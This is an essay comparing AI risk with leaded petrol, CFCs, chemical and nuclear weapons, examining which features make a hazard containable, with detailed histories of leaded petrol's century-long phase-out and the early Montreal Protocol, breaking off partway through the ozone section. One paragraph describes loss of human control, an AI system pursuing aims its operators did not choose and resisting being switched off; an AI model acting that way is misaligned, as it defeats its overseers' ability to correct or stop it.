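# AI risk compared with leaded petrol, ozone depletion, chemical weapons and other technological hazards: what makes a risk containable

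## What it means to contain a technological hazard, and why AI is compared with older ones

Industrial societies have an uneven record of controlling dangerous technologies, both those made to be useful that turned out to be harmful and those designed to do harm. Countries took lead out of petrol, but about a century passed between the first warnings and the last sale. They phased out most of the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Most governments have renounced chemical and biological weapons, but nine states keep nuclear weapons. People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these cases, some as proof that governments can control a dangerous technology and others as proof that they can't.

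Andrew Miller (2024) compares three products of early industrial chemistry in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I*, an essay for his newsletter Changing Lanes. Mustard gas, he says, never had any purpose but destruction. A laboratory accident drew attention to it in 1913, armies used it in 1917, and he counts it as outlawed by 1925, though the Geneva Protocol of that year banned only its use. An AI that designs biological weapons or improves itself beyond human control would belong in this class. Miller wants a non-proliferation agreement for such systems, above all between the United States and China. Dynamite was a tool for tunnelling, but the Prussian army used it against French fortifications three years after Alfred Nobel patented it, while the French were still waiting for licences to make their own. Miller concludes from this that AI tools should be widely available, especially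 to people who defend against attack. Leaded petrol solved a problem for car makers, who dismissed doctors' warnings. His remedy for this kind of hazard is to listen to critics before a product becomes standard.

These policies conflict when applied to, for example, an AI model that finds weaknesses in software. If the model resembles dynamite, every defender should have it. If it resembles mustard gas, nobody should release it. If it resembles leaded petrol, what matters is who examined it before it went on sale. Miller partly avoids the conflict by applying each comparison to "a given instance of AI" rather than to AI as a whole. That helps only if someone can tell in advance which comparison fits which instance, and a general-purpose model may fit all three.

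Other comparisons lead to other policies. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) derives audits and export controls from a comparison with nuclear technology, and retraining and wage insurance from one with the Industrial Revolution. From fifty years of computing, heyields the expectation that a few producers will dominate while use spreads to everyone. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and the regulation each one suggests. Maas also describes a 2011 experiment on the effect of such framing. People who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while people who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures, though most of them still preferred policing. Maas adds that an analogy is never simply wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, so the purpose has to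 be stated before the analogy can be judged.

### What the comparisons are for

Some writers only want to show that restraint is possible. Maas argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states and companies have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that people at the time thought inevitable. Elsewhere Maas counts about 160 candidate cases and says many still need analysis. One case is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever holds back, but only if somebody could have built the technology, had strong reasons to, and refrained. Electric cars might not qualify, since weak batteries may explain their loss to petrol engines a century ago better than any choice does.

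An older case can serve as a warning if the cause of the old failure is present again. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, observes that the world has avoided nuclear disaster through statecraft, luck and sometimes very narrow margins, and that nobody should count on the same luck with a technology beyond human control. That warning can apply even if AI does not resemble a bomb. Leaded petrol is likewise a fair warning wherever a company has a lucrative product and a motive to disbelieve its critics. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) points out that we learn something when we find that a policy that worked for an older technology would fail for AI.

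Borrowing an institution from an older hazard requires a much closer likeness, because the new hazard must have the property that the institution relied on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy "a satisfactory template" for AI arms control, but nuclear inspectors rely heavily on scarce material that they can measure and track. AI and robotics researchers pointed out in a 2015 open letter, quoted in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". Anyone who wants nuclear-style inspection for AI therefore has to find something else scarce that inspectors can track, and the usual candidate is the advanced computer chip.

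The most demanding use of these comparisons is to estimate how likely containment is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) transforms the economy. One of these events is that people do not deliberately slow AI down. To support doubt about this, the paper gives examples of technologies that people invented but never fully deployed. Examples alone are not enough to estimate a probability, which requires knowing how often people tried to contain a dangerous technology and what share of those attempts succeeded. That share cannot be calculated from five famous hazards, or from Maas's 160 candidates, which include no failures because he was collecting cases of restraint.

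Some people distrust these comparisons altogether. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to draw confident analogies. This seems right when analogies are used to estimate probabilities, and a good reason for caution when they are used as templates. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that restraint is possible, because that claim is about how people behave.

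### Ability, outcome and four kinds of containment

"Containment" was once the name of the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion (Axios, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023). Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, applies the word to technology in general. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar define it as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The extract in *From the Page* (2025) adds that this ability must exist at any stage of development or deployment.

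That definition describes a capacity. For judging history, it is more useful to define containment by its result, which is that law, treaties, market pressure or force keep a hazard's production, spread or use below the level at which it does unacceptable harm. A government can have the capacity without achieving the result. It may have every legal power to ban a fuel additive and still leave it on sale for fifty years. What counts as unacceptable also differs by hazard. Societies tolerate a certain number of road deaths every year, but might not tolerate the escape of even one virus.

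Containing a technological hazard can mean stopping its use, stopping its production, slowing its spread or limiting its damage. Stopping use can leave stockpiles in place. Under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, armies could still lawfully hold gas shells that their governments had promised not to fire first. Stopping production doesn't remove what has already been made, so old refrigerators keep leaking ozone-depleting gas long after factories have switched to other gases. Slowing spread limits how many people or states gain a capability, but doesn't take it away from those who already have it. Limiting damage means protecting people from a hazard that remains, with vaccines, filters or shelters.

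A hazard is often contained in some ways but not in others. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and few states own one, so use and spread look contained. Production does not, because thousands of the weapons exist. Two people may agree on all the facts, yet one may call nuclear weapons a success and the other a standing catastrophe.

### Features that might explain the outcomes

Why did some hazards yield and others not? The table lists nine features that may account for it.

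| Feature | The question | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical vulnerability (informally "bombability") | Does the hazard depend on facilities that an opponent can find and destroy? | Police can close a brewery, but they cannot find every kitchen where somebody brews beer. |
| Reversibility | Once the source shuts off, does the harm stop and the damage heal, and over how many years? | Loud music leaves nothing behind. Motor oil on a flower bed stays for years. |
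| Diffusion | How fast does the ability to make, copy or run the hazardous thing spread? | One cook posts a recipe online, and soon thousands can make the dish. |
| Timescale | How long do people take to respond, compared with how fast the hazard grows? | A town needs two years to approve a traffic light at a crossing where traffic doubles every year. |
| Substitutes | Can users get most of the same benefit without the hazard? | A household with central heating gives up its coal fire readily. |
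| Number of producers | How many firms or states have to comply? | An inspector can visit one waterworks every day, but not ten thousand private wells. |
| Visibility of harm | Can people see the damage and trace it to its source? | Smoke empties a kitchen. Carbon monoxide, which has no smell, does not. |
| Distinguishability | How easily can an outsider tell the dangerous use from harmless ones? | A shop assistant cannot tell which customer wants a kitchen knife for something other than cooking. |
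| Integration | How far does the dangerous use share facilities, people and secrets with ordinary industry or military work? | To inspect a business in a family's living room, a tax officer has to walk through the home. |

Diffusion is how widely the ability to make or run a technology has spread, while adoption is how widely the economy uses it. Millions of drivers adopted leaded petrol without being able to make the additive. Adoption determines how much a ban costs users, and a good substitute lowers that cost. Timescale includes the response lag, which is the time from the first credible warning to a binding rule, plus the time from that rule to the end of the practice. A country can be quick in one stage and very slow in the other.

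Distinguishability and integration both affect verification, the measurements, declarations and inspections by which parties check that others keep an agreement. When the dangerous use looks like the harmless one, inspectors have to look closely. When the dangerous use also shares buildings and staff with secret military work, close inspection reveals things the host wants to hide, so the host may refuse it. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this difficulty could not be overcome in the long run. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he wrote that any division of a technology into useful and harmful parts "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade", and that only an end to all technological progress would suffice. Every ban that has removed one product while the rest of its industry kept running is evidence against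 his view.

Because there are nine features and only five historical cases, several explanations will fit equally well. Comparative studies of arms control cover many more agreements, but they can rule out only some of these explanations.

### How developers make and run an AI model

A model like those behind today's chatbots starts as a huge set of more or less random numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre pass text, images and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Further training enables the model to follow instructions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and use "compute" to mean both the work and the chips that do it. The final numbers are the model weights. They fit in a file, and anyone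 with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, which is called inference and takes far less compute than training. Some developers publish the file, and anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model. Researchers keep raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute, so the same capability needs less hardware each year.

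Governments can intervene at each stage. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an international regime that would forbid training above a set amount of compute, gather all chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would undermine the compute limit. People could still run existing models, which the paper regards as not catastrophically dangerous. If models that dangerous already existed, the regime would also have to monitor small clusters able to run them. It would then have to control use as well as production, which is much harder.

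The harms considered here are of three kinds. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do damage, for instance to design a pathogen or break into computer networks. Accidents are harms from AI systems that nobody intended; Miller's example is Amazon's tool for screening job applicants, which learned from past hiring to mark women down. Loss of human control means that a system pursues aims its operators did not choose and cannot correct, possibly while resisting attempts to switch it off. The older hazards are good parallels for misuse and accidents but weak ones for loss of control. A virus can spread by itself and evolve, but neither a virus nor a cloud of gas can plan against the people trying to contain it.

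### The claim that technologies spread by default

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes to planes, has followed a "seemingly immutable law": it becomes cheaper and easier to use, and eventually spreads everywhere. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), a radio interview, Suleyman said he had found very few examples of people saying no to a technology. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are expensive and complex and require dangerous materials. He thinks AI has none of these protections. He said that only about 20 organisations could train the most powerful models at the time, but that 200 million people would probably be able to within a decade.

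The book adds that four features make AI and synthetic biology especially hard to contain: small groups can do disproportionate damage with them, they improve very fast, they can be used for almost any purpose, and they increasingly act without supervision. Rivalry between states, profit motives and the openness of research also make containment harder. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" but ends with the claim that containment must be possible.

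According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, professional historians are likely to find the picture of technology arriving in waves simplistic. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who remark that when influential people believe that technology drives history, their belief has consequences whether or not it is true. For example, a government that believes containment is hopeless is unlikely to attempt it.

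The sample is also a problem. According to a reviewer for Air University Press, the book counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the globe. But a technology is called "general-purpose" partly because it spread, so the list has the opposite fault from Maas's. Even if the law holds, it applies to useful functions. Refrigerators spread everywhere, as Suleyman would predict, while the gases that made them a threat to the ozone layer largely went out of production. For AI, the important question is whether its dangers can likewise be removed while keeping its useful functions, or whether the same capabilities make it both useful and dangerous.

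On a strict reading, Suleyman's explanation of the nuclear exception predicts that containment will succeed only where a hazard is expensive, complicated and difficult to handle. Leaded petrol was cheap and motorists all over the world used it, yet it disappeared from filling stations, which his explanation gives no reason to expect.

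## Leaded petrol: a danger known at the start and removed a century later

Lead went into petrol to stop engine knock, a rattle that occurs when fuel burns unevenly and that can damage the engine. From 1916 Charles Kettering's research laboratory at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, tested a series of additives. On 9 December 1921 a team under Thomas Midgley, who later also developed the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, found that tetraethyl lead stopped knock. Two to four grams of this liquid, costing about a penny, treated a gallon of petrol.

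The laboratory already knew of other ways to prevent knock. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, shows from company papers that GM had studied ethanol, or drinking alcohol, since 1916, and that petrol containing 10 to 20% alcohol resisted knock just as well. Drivers in Europe and Latin America used such blends. According to Phillips, in *Thomas Midgley, Jr. may have been the most environmentally disastrous person*, alcohol's drawbacks for GM were that it was cheap, easy to make and impossible to patent. Smithsonian Magazine adds that alcohol, unlike lead, could have replaced petrol altogether. That presumably mattered to Standard Oil of New Jersey, which joined GM in 1924 to sell the lead additive through a new company, the Ethyl Corporation. Midgley had estimated in 1923 that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

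Some historians have accepted the companies' claim that the modern car needed lead. Kovarik's documents make this hard to believe because they prove that the alternatives worked, but they don't prove that refiners could have supplied them everywhere at a penny a gallon.

In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, William Clark of the US Public Health Service wrote that the additive might be a "serious menace to public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. When the Service asked GM about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously but had collected no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923, and Midgley spent that month off work with lead poisoning.

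In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's new additive plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week, and more than thirty others went to hospital. Workers had already died at the GM and DuPont plants, and counts of the deaths at all three sites range from 13 to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol within weeks. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the additive in front of reporters.

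### The 1925 conference and the burden of proof

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925. On 20 May, the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a meeting in Washington with more than 100 people from industry and medicine. He told them that no federal law allowed him to regulate the additive, even if it proved harmful.

Kettering told the conference that only lead would prevent knock in most of the country's fuel. Three years earlier he had approved a paper in which Midgley listed alcohol and benzene as known cures for knock. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and an authority on industrial poisons, urged the companies to drop lead and look for a substitute, and in a corridor she called Kettering a murderer. The organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope. They closed the conference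 after one day instead of four or five.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had said in a speech a month earlier that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). Neither he nor Hamilton could prove this in 1925, because the fuel had been on sale for only two years.

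Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom GM had hired to investigate the factory deaths, used that gap to defend leaded petrol. He promised that the company would stop selling it at once if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should give up such a valuable material on the basis of opinion. M. de M. Touart, a New York hospital doctor, unsuccessfully proposed the opposite rule, that the fuel should stay off the market until somebody had shown it was not poisonous.

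Nriagu (1998), drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* why Kehoe's rule suited the company so well. Ethyl would have been right to sell leaded petrol if it turned out to be harmless. If it turned out to be harmful, proof would take decades, and Ethyl would keep selling it in the meantime while the public bore the damage. The promise to stop was also unenforceable. Every study leaves some uncertainty, so a company that pays for most of the studies can always find a reason to wait for another.

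A committee of medical experts studied the question for the next few months. It reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. One member estimated how much lead people would breathe in the street, using a test by Ethyl's laboratory that implied 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Independent measurements in the 1960s showed that the estimate was far too low. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at that time, but it warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease and asked for the investigation to continue.

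The Public Health Service declined to pay for further research, following Kehoe's advice that the industry most concerned should bear the cost. Sales resumed in 1926. The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. For the next four decades, nearly all American research on lead and health came from that laboratory.

Kehoe concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body and did no harm below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL; a decilitre is a tenth of a litre). According to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with men in the same factory who did not, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected, he went to a village in Mexico and found lead there too, but the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead, so he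 never had a lead-free comparison group.

The lead industry had one good argument. A spokesman, J. F. Cole, wrote in 1975 that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, so a rule that demands such proof would forbid almost everything. Touart's rule has that fault. But the industry ignored the many possible standards between proof of harm and proof of safety.

### What ended the deadlock

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and his own hair, so he built an ultra-clean laboratory to keep it out. This also let him measure how much lead there would be in the world without industry. In 1965 he estimated that the air of American cities held about 2,000 times the natural amount of lead, and American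 bodies about 100 times. He argued that the levels Kehoe called normal were only typical, and that being common did not make them harmless.

Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1966 he and Kehoe testified to a Senate subcommittee a week apart. Kehoe told the senators that he had as much experience of the subject as anyone alive.

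The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90%. GM chose to do this with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust whose platinum surfaces turn these gases into less harmful ones. A single tankful of leaded petrol can ruin the platinum, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of anyone's views on lead and health. GM no longer had a reason to resist the change, because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. By then it had been working on converters for at least four years.

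Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall opponents arguing against a health rule on the grounds that lead would disappear anyway as cars with catalytic converters replaced older ones. Bridbord and Hanson, who had drafted the rule in their first jobs at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wanted it partly to remove lead faster and partly as insurance in case somebody invented a clean engine that could tolerate lead. They had a point about speed, since 40% of the petrol Americans bought in 1985 still contained lead, ten years after converters arrived.

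The EPA issued the health rule in December 1973, after a court gave it thirty days to decide. The agency based the rule mainly on newer studies of lead in dirt and dust near roads, which small children swallow. It thought Patterson was probably right, but his results did not show how much harm a given amount of lead in petrol did, and the industry had spent years attacking them. Other federal departments opposed the rule, and drivers were queuing for fuel because of that autumn's oil embargo. The industry had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one did.

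Ethyl sued, and a panel of three judges threw the rule out in January 1975. The full appeals court restored it in March 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The decision replaced Kehoe's standard, after half a century, with one that a regulator could meet. The EPA still had to give evidence of danger but no longer had to wait until it was certain.

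Herbert Needleman published his best-known study after that decision, so the study cannot have caused it. Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, since teeth preserve a record of past exposure that blood does not. In 1979 he reported that, among children with no symptoms of lead poisoning, those with more lead in their teeth had lower IQ scores and behaved worse in class, after allowing for family background. A study of this kind cannot rule out every other difference between the children as the cause, but researchers elsewhere found the same pattern. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* reports that a 1990 analysis of twelve later studies, pooled together, confirmed it. Critics with ties to the industry twice accused Needleman of misconduct, and inquiries cleared him both times.

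His results mattered in the early 1980s, when deregulation nearly undid the phase-down. Bridbord and Hanson credit Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, with saving it by showing how closely children's blood lead followed petrol sales. The agency then cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986.

The EPA made cutting lead easier for refiners by introducing tradable credits. From late 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more. From 1985 it could also save unused credits for later, until the scheme ended in 1987. Refineries that could change cheaply went first and earned money by selling credits, while older ones bought credits and had longer to change. Sales of leaded petrol for American road vehicles ended in January 1996.

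### The end of sales elsewhere

Japan and most of western Europe had also given up leaded petrol by about 2000, but most poorer countries had not. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) press release *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021). UNEP set up a partnership that year with governments, campaigners and oil companies. Its staff paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, published a study to refute the belief that unleaded fuel damages engines, and helped African refineries to convert. Where local producers refused to change, they urged governments to import unleaded petrol. All of sub-Saharan Africa had switched by 2006.

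The remaining countries took another fifteen years. UNEP partly blames Innospec, the last company to make the additive, for the delay. Innospec operated from the United States and Britain, where motorists could no longer buy leaded petrol. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep selling the additive there. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021, 99 years and seven months after Midgley's discovery.

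Pilots can still buy leaded fuel in 2026. The American ban left out aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery and boats, and many small piston-engined planes still need a high-octane fuel that contains lead. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires American airports that sold this fuel in 2022 to keep offering it until the end of 2030, or until they can supply an approved unleaded replacement. Unlike in 1921, the lack of an accepted substitute is a large part of the reason lead is used.

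### What healed and what did not

Blood lead levels in American children fell quickly. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that nearly 80% of children under six had more than 10 µg/dL in the 1976–1980 round of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which tests blood from a sample of Americans. By 1999–2002, under 2% of young children were above that level. Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites an EPA figure that the median child's blood lead level fell 96% between 1976 and 2018.

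Manufacturers also took lead out of paint and food packaging, but the timing points to petrol as the main cause of the fall in blood lead. During the 1976–1980 survey, blood lead fell in step with the amount of lead in petrol. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* describes separate evidence from Shanghai, which began its phase-out in 1997. The share of children there with blood lead above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8% that year to 25.7% the next. The comparison has no control city, but few other changes could have worked so quickly.

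Lead does not break down. Nriagu estimates that American engines burned more than six million tons of it between 1926 and 1985, and some of that is still in city soil where children play. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* notes that the skeleton also stores lead and that the damage lead does is irreversible.

*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues (2022) that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or between two and three points each. More than 170 million of them, over half the population, had more lead in their blood as children than doctors consider acceptable. The total comes from a model, not from testing each person, and it depends on how many IQ points a child loses for each extra microgram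 of lead.

Estimates of deaths are less certain, and they cover lead from every source, including mines, smelters and battery recycling. WHO cites an estimate by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation of more than 3.5 million deaths in 2023, mostly from heart disease. The institute's earlier estimate for 2021 was 1.5 million, according to WHO's *Exposure to lead*. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimated 5.5 million for 2019. The figures differ because researchers have revised their view of how much lead harms the heart, and still disagree about it, not because exposure doubled or halved between those years. UNEP's claim that the end of leaded petrol saves 1.2 million lives a year also comes from a model and deserves the same caution.

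### Why it took so long, and why it worked

The response lag is easy to compute if Clark's letter of October 1922 counts as the first credible warning.

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official warning to first national US limit | October 1922 | December 1973 | 51 years |
| First national limit to end of US road sales | December 1973 | January 1996 | 22 years |
| End of US road sales to end of sales worldwide | January 1996 | July 2021 | 25 years |

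Forty-three of the first stage's 51 years passed before Patterson published his measurements, and only eight after. Most of the delay was the time it took to get independent evidence. But the Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter also arrived in those last eight years, so the evidence was not the only reason things moved quickly after he published.

Substitutes for lead in petrol existed in 1921 and throughout the next fifty years, but their availability alone did not end its use. They did make lead cheap to remove once governments wanted to do so. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that the savings in health care would be worth more than ten times the cost of switching. Drivers' engines still ran smoothly without lead, which is the main reason such a widely used product could disappear.

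Regulators had only a few producers to deal with, but those companies earned enormous profits from one product and could afford to fund the science and fight in court for decades. Even when Innospec was the only maker left, no government shut down its production, and the trade ended only as countries refused, one at a time, to buy.

How quickly authorities acted depended most on how visible the harm was. Five deaths in a week at Bayway led to bans within days. Leaded petrol also lowered the IQ of almost every child in the country by a few points, but authorities did nothing about this for half a century because parents could not see the loss and doctors could not trace it to petrol.

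Countries could ban leaded petrol without a treaty, because most of the harm fell near the roads where people burned the fuel. A country that banned it got healthier children whatever its neighbours did. Compliance was easy to check, since a chemist can find lead in a sample from any pump. The physical vulnerability of the plants that made the additive made little difference. New Jersey closed the Bayway plant in 1924, but the industry went on to produce far more of the additive than before.

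### The comparison with AI

In *AI and Gasoline*, Lauren Weinstein (2026), who runs a long-standing mailing list on privacy, argues that companies put lead in petrol for profit despite known dangers and known alternatives, and that technology companies now push large language models on the public in the same way. The harms he cites are polluting data centres, shortages of power and water, and worthless output. The comparison of motives is fair. The comparison of alternatives is much weaker, because GM had another liquid that did the same job, whereas Weinstein names no substitute for a language model. He thinks people could live without one, which is a different argument and harder to win.

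The history of producer-funded science is more useful for AI, and it shows that Miller's advice to listen to critics before a product becomes standard is not enough. Officials did listen in 1925, and their committee correctly noted that wider use might reveal slow damage. But nobody outside the industry had the money to find out, and nobody set a date to review the decision. If AI companies control most of the research into their own models' dangers and decide which results to publish, a regulator that hears every critic may still learn too little. It would need its own measurements and a set time to reconsider its decision.

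Kehoe's rule also resembles the demand that critics prove an AI system harmful before anyone restricts it. Cole's objection applies to the opposite demand, that developers prove a system safe, because nobody can test a general-purpose model in every situation. The 1976 judgment suggests a workable middle standard, under which a regulator may act on good evidence of serious risk. This part of the comparison fits well for slow harms spread thinly over many people, such as biased hiring decisions.

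Leaded petrol is a poor comparison for the worst dangers that people fear from AI. Lead did not copy itself or improve, and each year of delay added damage roughly in proportion to the fuel burned. Stopping in 1986 therefore prevented further poisoning about as well as stopping in 1936 would have, but it came too late for the people poisoned in between. A society can survive a fifty-year mistake of that kind, though with terrible harm. It might not survive a similar mistake with an AI system capable of sudden catastrophe, because the proof of harm that Kehoe asked for could be the catastrophe itself. A country also could not protect itself by acting alone, as Japan did with petrol, if the dangerous system were running somewhere else.

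## Ozone depletion: a global phase-out with few producers and available substitutes

The ozone layer, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Thomas Midgley, whose team had put lead into petrol, developed the first commercial chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safe coolant for refrigerators. CFCs do not burn, are barely poisonous and were cheap to make, and manufacturers later used them to propel hairspray, blow foam and clean circuit boards. Unlike the lead from petrol, CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a country that banned them alone would still lose ozone because of other countries' emissions.

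### How CFCs destroy ozone

Most industrial gases never reach the stratosphere in quantity, because rain washes them out or they react with other gases lower down. CFCs hardly dissolve in water and hardly react with anything, which is also why they were safe in a kitchen. They drift for years until air currents carry them above much of the ozone. The ultraviolet light up there, which ozone keeps from reaching the ground, is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule. The loose atom then takes part in two reactions:

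Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with a single oxygen atom, which forms another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine. The cycle repeats until the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms a compound that doesn't react with ozone. By then it has typically destroyed thousands of ozone molecules. Later reactions can free it again, and a common estimate is that one chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules during its whole time in the stratosphere. CFC-12, the most abundant of these gases, has always made up less than one part in a billion of the air.

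Antarctica loses far more ozone than this cycle can explain. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, describes how a ring of winter wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. The harmless chlorine compounds turn into forms on the cloud particles that spring sunlight can split. Single oxygen atoms are scarce there in spring, so the second reaction above is slow. But two ClO molecules can join and then break apart in sunlight, which frees both chlorine atoms. At some heights nearly all the ozone disappears within weeks.

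CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 50 years and CFC-12 of about 100, meaning that a little over a third of any release remains after that time. Nearly half the CFC-12 released in 1990 will still be in the air in 2066. Old refrigerators and insulating foam also leak CFCs for decades. Children's blood lead levels fell soon after countries removed lead from petrol, but the ozone layer would have stayed thin for most of a lifetime even after an immediate, complete ban on CFCs.

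### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1972 DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, was already asking where the gases went. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that DuPont invited other producers to a meeting that year because emissions were approaching a billion pounds a year. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on research. The paper is an insiders' history, co-written by a former head of the treaty's secretariat. The money went to universities and government laboratories around the world, and nobody in ozone science had the near-monopoly that Robert Kehoe's laboratory had in lead research.

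Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the chlorine hypothesis in *Nature* in 1974. They based it on laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. At a press conference they warned that a 10% loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFC sprays. Producers bought full-page advertisements that questioned the science, and the magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the two men were Soviet agents. In a 1975 advertisement, DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone, almost the same promise Kehoe had made about lead fifty years earlier.

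Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. The household-products company SC Johnson broke with its industry, switched to other propellants and advertised the change. Andersen and colleagues say that almost every American company had followed by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays. The alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's industry switched too. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but most of Europe did not. European manufacturers said there were no alternatives while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States.

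CFCs were still used in refrigeration and foam and as solvents, and the case for restricting these uses seemed to weaken. The US National Research Council estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut the estimate to between 2 and 4%. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation and set no limits on CFCs.

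Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was falling sharply every spring. Instruments at several Antarctic stations had recorded a loss of about 20% in 1981, but none of the scientists published the result or checked it with the others. Japanese researchers published first, in 1984, but did not recognise what the loss meant. Farman blamed CFCs, but his evidence did not establish the cause. Other scientists thought a change in the winds or a peak in solar activity might be responsible.

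The dispute was still open on 16 September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. That same month, a team led by NASA was flying a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the hole. The team found that ozone dropped steeply where chlorine monoxide rose, and released its first results about two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no part in the talks because nobody could explain it. It is hard to believe that it had no effect on the ministers, or on the voters who had seen NASA's pictures of it. Still, governments agreed to cut CFCs based on a theory, laboratory work and an unexplained hole, which is much less evidence than Kehoe would have demanded.

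| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning to first national bans on most CFC sprays | 1974 | 1978 | 4 years |
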